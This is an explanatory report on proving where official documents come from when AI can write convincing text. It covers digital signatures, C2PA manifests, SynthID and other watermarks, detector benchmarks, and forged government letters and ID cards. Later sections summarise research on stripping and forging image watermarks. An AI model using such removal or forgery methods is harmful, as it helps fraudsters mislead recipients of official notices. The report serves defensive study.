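# Marking and verifying the origin of official documents in the age of AI-generated text

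## What can a mark on a document tell its reader?

An official document is a letter, notice, form, certificate or warning that a public authority issues in its own name. People act on these documents: they pay a tax demand, turn up in court, hand over personal details or stay indoors during a storm. Generative AI systems can now write and lay out convincing imitations, and public bodies use the same systems to draft real documents. Much of the response so far has focused on marks that identify content as AI-made. Authorities can also make their own documents checkable, which is a much older approach.

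The two approaches serve different purposes. Suppose a fraudster, without using AI, copies a tax office's letterhead into a word processor, types a demand for 420 euros and adds the number of an account he controls. A sound test for AI-made content will correctly come back negative, even though the letter is forged.

Suppose a weather service asks an AI system to draft a storm warning. The forecaster on duty checks the draft, changes a wind speed and approves it, and the service posts it. The same test will come back positive, also correctly. Anyone who takes "AI-made" to mean "fake" will pay the fraudster and ignore the storm warning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which explain when AI text needs a visible label, include a similar case as a worked example, in which an official approves AI-generated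 safety warnings.

An issuer is the authority in whose name a document goes out, such as the tax office or the weather service. The AI system that drafted the warning and the company behind it are together a generator. An AI-origin mark is any label, metadata or watermark that identifies content as AI-made or AI-altered. Authentication means establishing that a document comes from its stated issuer and that nobody has altered it since.

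| | Genuine: the stated issuer sent it | Forged: someone else sent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Made with AI** | A storm warning that an AI system drafted and an official approved | A false tax demand that a fraudster had a chatbot write |
| **Made without AI** | A tax demand that a clerk typed | A false tax demand that a fraudster typed |

An AI-origin mark helps a reader tell the rows of this table apart. The recipient of a letter needs to tell the columns apart.

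Archivists have long worked on the recipient's problem. Millar (2004), in *Authenticity of Electronic Records*, a report for UNESCO and the International Council on Archives, accepted a definition under which an authentic record is provably what it purports to be, comes from the person who purports to have sent it, and dates from the time it purports to. The definition has no condition about the tool that produced the record. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for companies that make or use generative AI, acknowledges a corresponding limit of AI labels, stating that visible disclosure is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not about trustworthiness.

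The field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. The glossary of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of available techniques by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "authenticity" as being genuine and trustworthy about source or origin. It defines "content authentication" as determining that content is authentic, "i.e., that it is not synthetic". By those definitions, the storm warning has authenticity but fails content authentication. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the specification of an industry standard for attaching signed records of origin to files, uses a third meaning, in which authenticity is a set of facts that software can cryptographically verify as free from tampering.

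An AI-origin mark could still be indirect evidence of forgery, but the strength of that evidence depends on who uses AI. If, hypothetically, 80% of forged tax letters and only 1% of genuine ones carry a mark, finding one multiplies the odds of forgery by 80. If the tax office starts drafting half of its letters with AI, that multiplier falls to 1.6. If fraudsters then learn to strip marks, so that just 10% of forgeries still carry one, it falls to 0.2, and a mark becomes evidence that the letter is genuine. The mark is most useful against forgery while authorities avoid AI and fraudsters leave marks in place, and neither condition looks likely to last.

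Genuine documents can also be wrong. In January 2026 the US National Weather Service office in Missoula posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map that showed two nonexistent towns, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". *‘Whata Bod’*, Mellen's report for the Washington Post, quoted the agency's explanation that a local office had used AI to create the base map. Authentication would have succeeded, because the forecast did come from the Weather Service. An AI label might have prompted readers to check the place names. But a forecast that the agency's Rapid City office posted on 25 November 2025 had misspelled locations and carried the logo of Gemini, Google's AI system (the agency did not confirm that AI made the image). A reader who took that logo as a sign of forgery would have rejected a real forecast.

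### The kinds of mark

A visible label is a word, icon or logo that people can see without any software, such as "AI-generated" at the foot of a page. Anyone can add one, and anyone with basic editing software can remove it.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as who created the file, when, and with what program. Common image and document formats have standard fields for it. Anyone with a copy of the file can rewrite or delete those fields, and social media platforms often remove them.

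A watermark here means a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. In an image, the pattern lies in tiny changes to the pixels. In text, it lies in word choice. At each step the generator slightly favours certain words over equally suitable ones, and a matching detector checks whether the favoured words appear more often than chance would predict. Each watermarking method generally needs its own detector, so a reader with a suspicious letter may have to try the detectors of several AI companies.

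Logging and fingerprinting leave no mark on the document. With logging, the company that runs the generator keeps a verbatim copy of each output and can search those copies when somebody submits a text. With fingerprinting, it keeps a condensed description of each output that stays similar after cropping or compression. The European Commission's code suggests logging for text and fingerprinting for sound and images, as optional additions to other marks. Because the company holds the evidence, a fraudster cannot strip it from a letter, but he can reword the letter until the search misses it or use a generator that keeps no records. NIST noted in 2024 that nobody had yet extensively studied the approach or its privacy implications, which seem serious when a company stores every letter its customers write.

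A forensic detector is a program that uses traces in the content, rather than a mark, to guess whether AI made it. It is the only one of these tools that could work when a generator's operator refuses to cooperate. The code's drafters concluded in June 2026 that forensic detectors were not mature enough to meet the quality requirements of EU law.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a file with a secret key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. For example, a tax office could use its secret key to sign the line "Pay 420 euros by 15 March to account 7731", and the recipient could check the signature with the office's public key.

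1. The office hashes the line. A hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length. The toy version adds up the digits and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The digits here add up to 30, so the hash is 30.
2. The office signs the hash with its private key, which is the number 7. It raises 30 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 24. That is the signature, and the office sends it along with the line.
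3. The recipient's software takes the office's public key, the numbers 3 and 33, which the office has published. It raises 24 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 30.
4. The software also hashes the line as it arrived. If the result is 30, the two values match and the signature is valid.

If a fraudster intercepts the line and changes the account to 7739, the digits add up to 38, the hash becomes 5, and the check fails. To make the check pass, he needs a number whose third power leaves a remainder of 5. With numbers this small, he could find it by trial and error (it is 14). Real keys in this scheme, called RSA, use numbers hundreds of digits long, and there is no known way to find the number he needs without the private key in a practical amount of time on today's computers. The toy hash is also much too weak, because swapping two digits of the account number leaves the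 total unchanged. A real hash function gives a completely different value after any change, even to a single comma.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly this data. The recipient still has to know who holds the key, usually from a certificate in which an organisation that the recipient's software already trusts vouches for the link between the key and a name. The signature does not make the content true. NIST compares its role to notarisation, in that the signer attested to the data at a certain time but may have been mistaken.

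It therefore matters whose key signed the document. The European Commission's code commits the AI companies that sign it to attach digitally signed metadata to the files their systems produce, including PDFs. If a fraudster asks such a system for a false tax demand as a PDF, the file may arrive with a valid signature from the AI company. Content Credentials work on the same principle. The software or device that makes a file also makes a manifest, a signed record containing statements about the file's origin and hashes that tie those statements to the content. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity. To authenticate a document in the recipient's sense, the issuer has to sign it, and tax offices, courts and registries have several ways to sign what they send.

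### The four forms of a document

A letter rarely stays in its original form. A court might email a summons as a PDF. The recipient pastes a paragraph of it as plain text into a message to a friend and prints the whole document for a lawyer, whose assistant photographs the printout. The wording stays the same throughout, but whether a mark survives each change depends on where it is in the document.

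| Form | Metadata and signature of the original file | Watermark in the wording | Visible label or printed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare text, as in a message | Lost | Stays, if the passage is long enough | Lost, unless someone copies it too |
| File, such as a PDF | Stay | Stays | Stays |
| Picture, such as a screenshot | Lost | Stays, but someone must first turn the picture back into text | Stays, if it is in the frame |
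| Paper | Lost | Stays, but someone must first turn the page back into text | Stays |

The European Commission's code calls bare text "free-form text" and text inside a file format "containerised text". It accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, since such text cannot carry metadata. It exempts passages shorter than 200 tokens (the units in which language models produce text, on average somewhat shorter than a word), because short passages have too little room for a watermark. A payment reminder may well be shorter than that. Moving a document onto paper or a screen and back into a file is called the "analog hole". A file signature no longer verifies after this, because it covers the exact data of the PDF, and a photograph of the printout is different data even when every word is legible.

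A photograph of a document may carry a new signature of its own. A phone that supports Content Credentials signs a manifest for each picture it takes. If somebody uses it to photograph a forged summons, the picture will have valid credentials, which accurately record that the phone took it but don't show whether the summons is genuine. Archivists recognized the general problem well before generative AI. InterPARES, a research project on keeping electronic records authentic, concluded that sending a record from one place to another always puts its authenticity at risk.

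Watermarks are easier to preserve in photographs and videos than in letters and forms. People crop, compress and repost photographs and videos, which often removes the metadata, but the results are usually still image or video files made of pixels. A designer who spreads a watermark across the pixels can therefore concentrate on a limited set of changes, such as compression, resizing and cropping, although filming a screen is an awkward exception for video. Offices routinely convert letters and forms into other formats, including by retyping them.

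### Invented scenes and false authority

AI-origin marks were developed mostly out of worry about fabricated scenes. The European Commission defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, and it treats published text separately. The focus on scenes makes sense for pictures, because a photograph persuades people by the fact that a camera had to be there. If a generator made the picture of a flooded street, no camera was there, and the picture loses most of its value as evidence. A viewer who learns that an image is AI-made therefore knows much of what they wanted to know, but not all of it, since a real photograph of a different flood misleads just as well.

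People pay a tax demand because the tax office has the power to collect, not because of what the page depicts or how someone produced it. A forger exploits that power, and can do so with a chatbot, a word processor or a stolen sheet of headed paper. Worries about AI-generated images and forged documents overlap when someone edits a scan of a genuine document with an AI image tool, for example to change the name on a certificate. A mark left by the tool would then be informative, because the issuer had no reason to put its certificate through it.

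Forgery of this sort is far older than computers. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989), an introduction to the study of whether documents are genuine, recounts how the humanist Lorenzo Valla showed in the fifteenth century that the Donation of Constantine, a supposed fourth-century grant to the pope, was a forgery. In 1681 the Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon made such work systematic by comparing the ink, script, formulas and seals of about two hundred documents. Both men looked for signs that a document had not come from its supposed issuer. The ancient world had used a simpler test, treating a document as authentic because a temple, public office or archive kept it. Eventually people began to bring forgeries to the record offices to gain the standing that came with being stored there, and Justinian's sixth-century civil code had to include practical rules for recognising them.

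## How is AI used to forge official documents, and can the forgeries be spotted without a mark?

In September 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, a forged letter in the name of Tate Reeves, the governor of Mississippi, appeared on Facebook. It carried his portrait, the state seal and an imitation of his signature, and announced that the state would end its mask requirement at the beginning of October. The date was believable because the real order ran only until 30 September, as PolitiFact (2020) explained when it rated the post false. The prose was less convincing, and The Independent, in *Mississippi* (2020), quoted a line about masks that "must be worn on or in they establishments". The state's emergency management agency exposed the letter on Twitter, and the governor's spokeswoman called it "absolutely fake". Officials did not know who had made it.

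In December 2026 the Mississippi Department of Public Safety warned residents about another false document in Reeves's name, and this time called it AI-generated. The details come from a local station's report quoted in *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (Bureau of AI, 2026), an entry in an online register of AI incidents. The fake advisory announced statewide restrictions from 1 January 2027 on trail rides, bonfires, horseback gatherings and other large outdoor events. It carried state seals, agency identifiers, a fabricated signature and a QR code. The department said the document had no legal authority and asked people not to share it or scan the code, and to check announcements through official state channels.

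The evidence that AI made the 2026 advisory is the department's own statement. The register grades the case "Confirmed", but it uses that grade whenever a company, official or court has made a statement. According to the register, nobody has reported who made the document or with which tool. SuperTalk Mississippi's headline, *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026), also attributes the description to the department. The department may well be right, but it could expose the forgery whether or not AI was used, because the state knows which advisories its governor has issued. State officials exposed the 2020 letter the same way.

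### Forgeries with and without AI

There is much stronger evidence of AI use for a picture that a user of X posted on 26 November 2026 as his "army callup papers". The letter, under the heading of the UK Ministry of Defence, ordered a medical trainer to report to a barracks in Edinburgh in January. It had a confidentiality marking, a reference to an Act of Parliament and the defence secretary's signature. It was probably a joke, because it also told him to buy his own helmet on Amazon or eBay and to play at least 40 hours of the video game *Call of Duty*, but the fact-checking site Lead Stories investigated it. Its article *FAKE UK 'Notice Of Compulsory Military Service'* (2026) reports that the ministry's press office replied, "This is fake," and that OpenAI's public verification tool found a SynthID watermark, which indicated that someone had made the picture with OpenAI's image generator.

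A forgery in Bexley, a London borough, did more visible harm. Nobody reported any use of AI in it, and a word processor and a printer would have been enough to make it. In August 2026 someone put letters through residents' doors under the council's coat of arms, supposedly from its Development Management Team. Lead Stories' *FAKE Letter From The London Borough Of Bexley* (2026) reports that the letter asked people to keep their daughters and dogs indoors. A resident read it out in a video, and a political party reposted the video on X with the statement that Bexley had become a "borough of sanctuary" for refugees. The resident later took the video down and wrote that the fake letters had frightened half the area, but still suggested a protest. The council put a warning at the top of its website and referred the matter to the police.

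Some forgeries contain factual errors that local people can spot. WCBI's *New scam reported across some areas in Mississippi* describes a text message with an image of a "Court-Ordered Mandatory Collection Notice" that had the state seal, what looked like a county court's letterhead and a QR code. Toll evasion was among the listed offences, but Mississippi has no toll roads or bridges, and its courts do not send such notices by text message. The station did not mention AI, and a reader who knew the state has no toll roads could recognize the forgery without knowing whether AI was used.

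### Forged identity cards

Identity documents have their own research literature because banks and online services increasingly accept photographs of them from customers they never meet. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) surveys 53 publications and also collects real cases. The best known is OnlyFake, an underground website that sold pictures of passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents, which Das and colleagues describe as AI-generated.

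It is unclear how much of that work AI did. OnlyFake advertised "neural networks", but Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, compared its public samples with those of similar services and suspects that it mostly filled in ready-made templates. If so, AI supplied at most the portraits, the signatures and some blending of the background. VerifTools, a competing service, left traces of ordinary image-editing software in the metadata of its pictures. Media reports describe OnlyFake documents getting past the identity checks of companies such as Coinbase and PayPal. If Vinogradov is right, these cases mainly show that checks on uploaded pictures were weak against old methods.

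Das and colleagues also list a 2025 case in which Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, reportedly used generative AI to forge South Korean military identity cards for phishing messages to people in the defence sector. A card in a phishing email only has to look right at a glance, not pass a border guard's inspection. In 2024 the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, warned that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate identity documents for bank and loan fraud. In 2025 a public demonstration in Bengaluru showed that a generative model could produce realistic copies of two of India's most widely used cards, Aadhaar and PAN, though it did not show how often criminals make such forgeries.

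### What the counts cover

Official statistics tend to count all document forgeries together, without separating out those made with AI. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) cites German federal police figures showing a 15.9% rise in reported cases between 2019 and 2023. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period, so the increase is weak evidence about AI. Police statistics also depend on how many victims come forward.

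The larger figures in circulation cover more than forged documents. Das and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related cybercrime in 2025, with losses above $800 million, and about $27 billion in US identity fraud in 2024. The complaints cover all kinds of AI-related cybercrime, and the identity fraud total includes cases in which nobody forged a document. They also cite a survey by the research firm Forrester and the credit bureau Experian, in which 69% of organisations in India considered their identity checks inadequate against AI-generated documents. That result measures concern rather than actual fraud, and Experian has a commercial interest in it because it sells identity checks and fraud prevention. Das and colleagues caution that such reports vary in how much evidence they disclose.

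Incident registers can't show what share of forgeries involve AI either. Bureau of AI finds its cases through news feeds and warns that they reflect only what people have disclosed. A register of AI incidents leaves out cases like the Bexley letter by design. None of the figures above gives the proportion of forged official documents that involve AI.

### Detectors on pictures of documents

Forensic detectors do not need a watermark, but most of their training data is photographs of everyday scenes. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these detectors also work on documents.

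The difficulty in such a test is keeping everything else equal. Fu and colleagues took 545 photographs of documents, including books, receipts and tickets, and 545 of ordinary scenes. They used only camera photographs, not scans, so that differences in how the images were captured would not be mistaken for differences in subject. They had the same image generators redraw both sets, varying how much of each original could change, and saved every output at the same JPEG quality so that a detector could not rely on differences in file format.

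Fu and colleagues ran six existing detectors on the results without retraining them. A detector gives each picture a score, and pictures that score above a threshold chosen by the user count as AI-made. The researchers set each threshold so that 95% of real pictures passed as real, then measured the share of AI-made pictures that each detector caught.

| Detector | AI-made scenes caught | AI-made documents caught |
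|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% |
| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| DRCT | 14.4% | 19.0% |
| Effort | 2.9% | 5.3% |

DRCT and Effort did slightly better on documents but missed most of the fakes in both sets. AUC, a measure that does not depend on a threshold, is the probability, in percent, that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect detector gets 100. All six detectors had a lower AUC on documents, by 7.15 points on average.

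The detectors' failure cannot be fully explained by how close the redrawn documents were to the originals. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the generator FLUX.1-dev redrew almost the whole picture at its highest setting, and MIRROR still caught only 55.4% of the documents, compared with 90.3% of the scenes.

These rates would make the detectors hard to use in an office. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 photographed tax letters, of which 100 are AI forgeries, and screens them with DDA, the best of the six. It catches 59 forgeries and misses 41. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine letters, which is 495. Only about one flagged letter in nine is a forgery. The example leaves out forgeries that a human typed.

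### Why text helps

Much of a document is blank paper, yet detectors commonly examine only a crop from the centre of the image, on the assumption that any part will do. Fu and colleagues tested this assumption by scoring 25 crops from each image and comparing the highest score with that of the central crop. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.241 for scenes and 0.327 for documents. The same forged page can therefore pass or fail depending on which part the detector examines.

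Generators tend to leave traces around printed characters, which have sharp edges and fine detail, while an even background offers little to analyse. The detector DDA caught 44.6% of the fakes on crops without text and 63.1% on crops with the densest text. B-Free caught 42.7% and 58.5%. Of the five detectors in this test, only OmniAID gained nothing from text.

An earlier benchmark, TextFake, had found the opposite, with detection getting worse as text became denser. Fu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the threshold. Dense text makes real and fake easier to separate, but it also gives lower scores. To pass 95% of genuine crops, B-Free needed a threshold of 0.779 where there was no text and 0.214 where there was a lot. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a detector will miss many fakes on a full page of text and look worse than it is. Setting the threshold properly requires a supply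 of genuine documents of the same kind, which a tax office has but someone who has received a single letter does not.

### Newer generators and small edits

Fu and colleagues' main benchmark, AIGDoc, contains about 27,000 AI-made images from 13 generation methods, including recent ones such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano-Banana-2. It has equal numbers of real and AI-made images, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, averaged 70.2%. On documents that GPT-Image-2 generated from a description, eight of the nine scored between 47% and 51.3%, about the same as guessing. The ninth, Effort, reached 74.2%, despite doing so badly in the first test.

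A forger who starts from a real document has less to fake. Fu and colleagues simulated this by having image-editing models change only a sensitive detail, such as an amount, a date or a key term, and leave the paper, layout and lighting of the photograph unchanged. When Nano-Banana-2 made the edits, none of the nine detectors scored above 55%.

The worst results were for born-digital documents, which are created as electronic files rather than photographed on paper. SICA, a detector designed for document forgery as well as AI images, was right on 8.3% of the images in one of these sets, far worse than guessing. Half of the images were genuine, so SICA must have labelled at least 83% of the genuine documents as AI-made. On another set, B-Free was right 17.5% of the time, so it rejected at least 65% of the genuine documents. Fu and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on camera pictures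 do not carry over to digital ones. Many official letters now reach people as electronic files, so this weakness would affect genuine government mail.

Better training helps. Fu and colleagues trained a detector on 46,000 photographed documents and applied it to the part of each page with the most text. It averaged 85.3% over the whole benchmark and 83.9% on GPT-Image-2, but only 60.6% on Nano-Banana-2's edits of photographed documents and exactly 50% on that model's edits of born-digital ones.

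### What an expert can see

Vinogradov's January 2026 study of identity documents is more reassuring at first sight. Vinogradov examined the output of generators including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana as a document examiner would, and concluded that they imitate how an identity card looks but not how it is made. Real cards are made with processes such as laser engraving and offset printing, each of which leaves its own texture. When the models replaced a portrait that should have looked engraved, the result was closer to a grey digital photograph. They also smoothed away background security patterns, garbled the tiny text, and damaged parts of the card they were told to leave alone, and several added bears when asked for a California driving licence.

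The study consists of expert judgements on selected examples, and Vinogradov does not present it as a benchmark. Its findings are compatible with the poor results of Fu and colleagues, because an examiner who knows how a state makes its cards has evidence that a program trained on holiday pictures lacks. Vinogradov adds that the examiner's advantage depends on a sharp picture. Blur, compression and bad lighting hide the details that reveal a forgery, and a forger can supply a bad picture on purpose. Most people could not use these details even in a sharp picture, because they see faces all day and notice when one looks wrong but have no such feel for documents.

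Forgeries of ordinary official letters are also harder to spot. A tax demand on office paper has no hologram, engraving or microprint for an AI generator to get wrong, and the genuine letter is printed on much the same kind of printer a forger would use.

Automated checks on identity cards do well mainly when a forger has to show a physical object to a camera. Printing a fake card or displaying it on a screen leaves dots and interference patterns that software can learn to recognise. Uploading a manipulated file directly leaves none of these, and Das and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of attack. None of the 26 teams in the DeepID Challenge, a 2025 competition on manipulated identity documents, had a method that could handle carefully blended changes to small text fields. Das and colleagues also tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards they had not seen before.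 At strict security settings, even the strongest model accepted more than a quarter of the cards as genuine.

### Detectors of AI-written prose

When a letter arrives as plain text, only its wording can be examined. Programs that try to recognise AI-written prose often use a language model to estimate how likely each word was, given the words before it, and treat a long run of likely words as a sign that a machine wrote the passage. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart.

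Both approaches work poorly on official prose. The wording of "You may appeal within 30 days of the date of this letter" is highly predictable because it comes from a statute or a template. A detector that relies on predictability is therefore liable to flag the work of a clerk who has never used AI. Formal notices are also often short, which leaves little text to judge.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text could not always tell a forged letter from a genuine one. A fraudster can copy a genuine tax demand word for word and change only the account number. A program that looks only at wording would have to give the two letters practically the same score. A perfect detector would flag both if the tax office drafted its template with AI, and neither if a clerk wrote it.

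Chatbots have made bad grammar a less useful sign of forgery. Grammatical errors were a good reason to doubt the Mississippi mask letter of 2020, but a forger today can have a chatbot correct the text in seconds. A reader who relies on spotting bad English will then trust the forgery more than they should.

### Checks against known facts

Some checks compare a document with what its issuer is known to do, regardless of whether AI was used. Spotting the toll evasion charge in a state without toll roads was an informal example. Schmidberger and colleagues describe a systematic version, a document-checking platform for which the criminal investigation office of the German state of Baden-Württemberg supplied data. Its rules test, for instance, whether the issue date was a working day in the issuing country and whether the document number is unique in the database. Another rule checks whether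 the numbers on documents of the same type rise with their dates of issue.

Writing such rules takes programmers a lot of time, so Schmidberger and colleagues trained two small language models to write them from plain descriptions. Without training on the platform's own code and data, the models almost never produced a working rule. With it, their success rates on the test tasks were mostly between 10% and 50%, depending on the model, the difficulty and how strictly the researchers scored the output. Both models can run on a single graphics card, which the police need because they cannot send case files to an outside company. Larger models would probably do better.

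A similar idea has worked for identity cards. Genuine cards of one type differ very little, so a card that differs from the rest, or a cluster of cards with the same oddity, is worth checking. In a study reviewed by Das and colleagues, Li and colleagues grouped 20,448 Canadian cards by similarity and found 276 cases of physical fraud, 222 of which existing detectors had missed.

Checks of this kind catch forgers who do not know the issuer's habits, whether or not they use AI, but miss those who copy a real document and keep its date and number plausible. Schmidberger and colleagues stress that a document that triggers a warning may still be genuine, and that an expert has to decide.

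## How do marks on images and video work, and do they survive?

A watermark is much easier to detect than the stray traces a generator leaves, because the company that runs the generator changes each picture in a way it chose in advance, and the detector tests for that one change. Watermarking works particularly well on pictures and video, so watermarks there are the standard for judging marks on letters and forms.

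### Hiding a pattern in pixels

A simple textbook method might start with a grey picture of 512 by 512 pixels, 262,144 in all, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white).

1. The company makes a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 at random to every pixel.
2. It adds the pattern to the picture. About half of the pixels become one step brighter and the rest one step darker, which nobody can see.
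3. To test a picture, the detector subtracts the average brightness from every pixel, multiplies each result by the pattern's +1 or −1 at that position, and averages the products.
4. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the average is close to 0. In a marked picture every pixel contributes an extra 1 (since −1 times −1 is also 1), so the average is close to 1.

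If brightness typically varies by about 50 steps, chance alone moves the average by roughly 50 divided by the square root of the number of pixels, here 50/512, or about 0.1. The mark's score is ten times that. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area raises the chance variation to about 0.2, so the mark's score is still five times larger. No single pixel matters much, so plenty of evidence remains after compression or a caption across the middle. A one-page letter, by contrast, has only a few hundred words, and changing one visibly alters the text.

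If somebody rotates the picture by two degrees, the fixed pattern no longer lines up with the pixels. And if the company puts the same pattern on every picture, anyone who collects enough of them can estimate it.

### SynthID

Google's SynthID replaces the fixed pattern with two neural networks (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one that contains the mark. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score for whether the mark is there. Google trains the two together. In each round, the encoder marks some pictures, software randomly edits marked and unmarked ones with changes such as cropping, rotation, compression or recolouring, and the decoder sorts them into marked and unmarked. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes.

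An encoder adds the mark to a picture, and a decoder checks whether a picture is marked. Training adjusts both so that the decoder can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones as often as possible after random edits, while the visible difference between the original and its marked version stays below a fixed limit. A looser limit allows a mark that survives edits better, but people may notice it.

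SynthID can also hide a short message, called the payload. The version Google offers to other companies fits 136 bits (binary digits) into 512 by 512 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is nearly 5,800 values for each bit. The payload can show which company's system made the picture, so several generators can share a detector. Video has even more room because SynthID marks the frames, and a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 of them.

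Some research systems instead mark the picture during generation. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, and these systems hide the mark in that noise. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise. This method need not reduce picture quality, but it ties the mark to one generator's design. Google chose to mark finished pictures so that one method would work for all its current and future models.

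### Who uses marks in 2026

Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its SynthID watermark by October 2025. A year later it put the total at more than 180 billion pieces of content, including content from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, alongside the Content Credentials it already attached. It uses both because metadata holds more detail and a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI has discontinued Sora, its video generator.

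Until recently the public could not easily check for these marks. OpenAI opened a page for checking its own images in May 2026. On 7 October Google launched a public detector for content from its own and its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Romero (2026) writes in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector will cover Apple's models "soon".

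Coverage is still patchy. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with popular generative AI products. Seven did not appear to have one, although new laws in California and the EU had just introduced requirements for them. Only one of the available detectors recognised all the test images that its own company's system made. A forger can also choose a generator that adds no mark, and then even a perfect detector finds nothing.

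### Ordinary edits

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with published alternatives on 10,000 photographs. They put each photograph through 30 edits that people commonly make on phones and computers, including cropping, rotation, compression, colour filters and overlaid text. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked photographs on average, then measured the share of marked photographs it caught.

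| Watermark | Edits of random strength | Edits at full strength | Several edits at once, at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID (partner version) | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
| WAM (Meta) | 90.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 88.8% | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 27.5% |

These are Google's measurements of its own product, but the gap is wide. The most durable marks in some categories also reduced image quality. StegaStamp survived every kind of added noise, but raters noticed more flaws in its images than in any other system's.

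Forensic detectors perform far worse than this. In Fu and colleagues' first test, every detector missed at least two in five AI-made documents, even at a false alarm rate fifty times as high.

### Deliberate removal

Cropping a picture to fit a phone screen is very different from trying to remove its watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive, but research from 2026 suggests that attacks are still too easy.

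*MarkNull* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made 20 images with Google's Imagen 3, applied several removal methods, and asked Google's Gemini assistant whether the SynthID watermark was still there. The watermark withstood one of the simpler methods but failed badly against the more advanced ones. The sample was small and asking an assistant is an indirect test, so the experiment cannot give a reliable success rate, but it does show that people outside Google can remove the deployed mark from an image.

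In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev and Marchant (2026) tested a cruder attack on other watermarks, adding a second watermark on top of the first. This reliably suppressed the original signal across 96 combinations of image collection, original watermark and added watermark. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor a copy of the detector. A picture that passes through two companies' tools could also lose the first company's mark by accident.

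Marks in the starting noise have had similar trouble. In tests reported in *PGID* (2026), detectors found almost none of these watermarks after a removal attack. One scheme, T2SMark, remained fairly easy to detect, but its payload was recovered no more accurately than by chance. The researchers then changed how the detector reconstructs the noise, and detection returned to nearly 100% on the same attacked pictures. That is encouraging, because a company can update a detector at any time but cannot re-mark pictures it has already released. However, attackers will presumably target the new detector next.

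Removing a watermark can also leave evidence. *RemTraceNet* (2026) covers 23 removal methods and 10 watermark set-ups. A small number of examples was enough to train a program to tell pictures that had gone through a given removal method from clean ones. But each method needs a program trained specifically for it, and somebody checking a single letter would not have all 23.

A missing watermark was already weak evidence that a picture is genuine, and removal attacks make it weaker.

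### Planting a mark

A forged mark could harm a public authority more than a missing one. If someone copies an AI watermark onto a photograph of a real evacuation notice, a working detector will identify the picture as AI-generated, and people may ignore the notice.

In the tests in *PGID*, detectors accepted nearly 100% of the pictures with forged marks, although a modified detector lowered the rate. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports a test of Gaussian Shading, a widely studied scheme, in which attackers copied the hidden code from a marked picture onto unmarked ones. The detector read 99.7% of the bits correctly. When the researchers tied the code to the content of each picture, so that it could be decoded correctly only there, the figure fell to 49.6%, about what guessing would give.

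As a further defence, Google trains SynthID to tie each mark to its picture. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes a method, designed specifically with such content-dependent marks in mind, that can remove or forge a mark using a single marked picture and no access to the watermarking system. Gowal and colleagues suggest a second check, in which Google could accept a mark only if the picture also matched a stored fingerprint of something its generator had produced. The mark copied onto the evacuation notice would fail this check, because no fingerprint of the notice exists. The check requires a large database, which produces more false matches as it grows.

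### Signed records

A watermark holds very little information, whereas a C2PA manifest for an AI-generated picture of a receipt, for example, can record which tool made the file, when, and what happened to it afterwards.

1. The generator's software writes statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. Every manifest needs at least two. One lists actions, here "created", with a code meaning that a trained algorithm made the media. The other, the hard binding, contains a hash of the file.
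2. The software gathers references to the assertions in a single record, the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key. The result is the claim signature.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into the manifest and stores that in the file.
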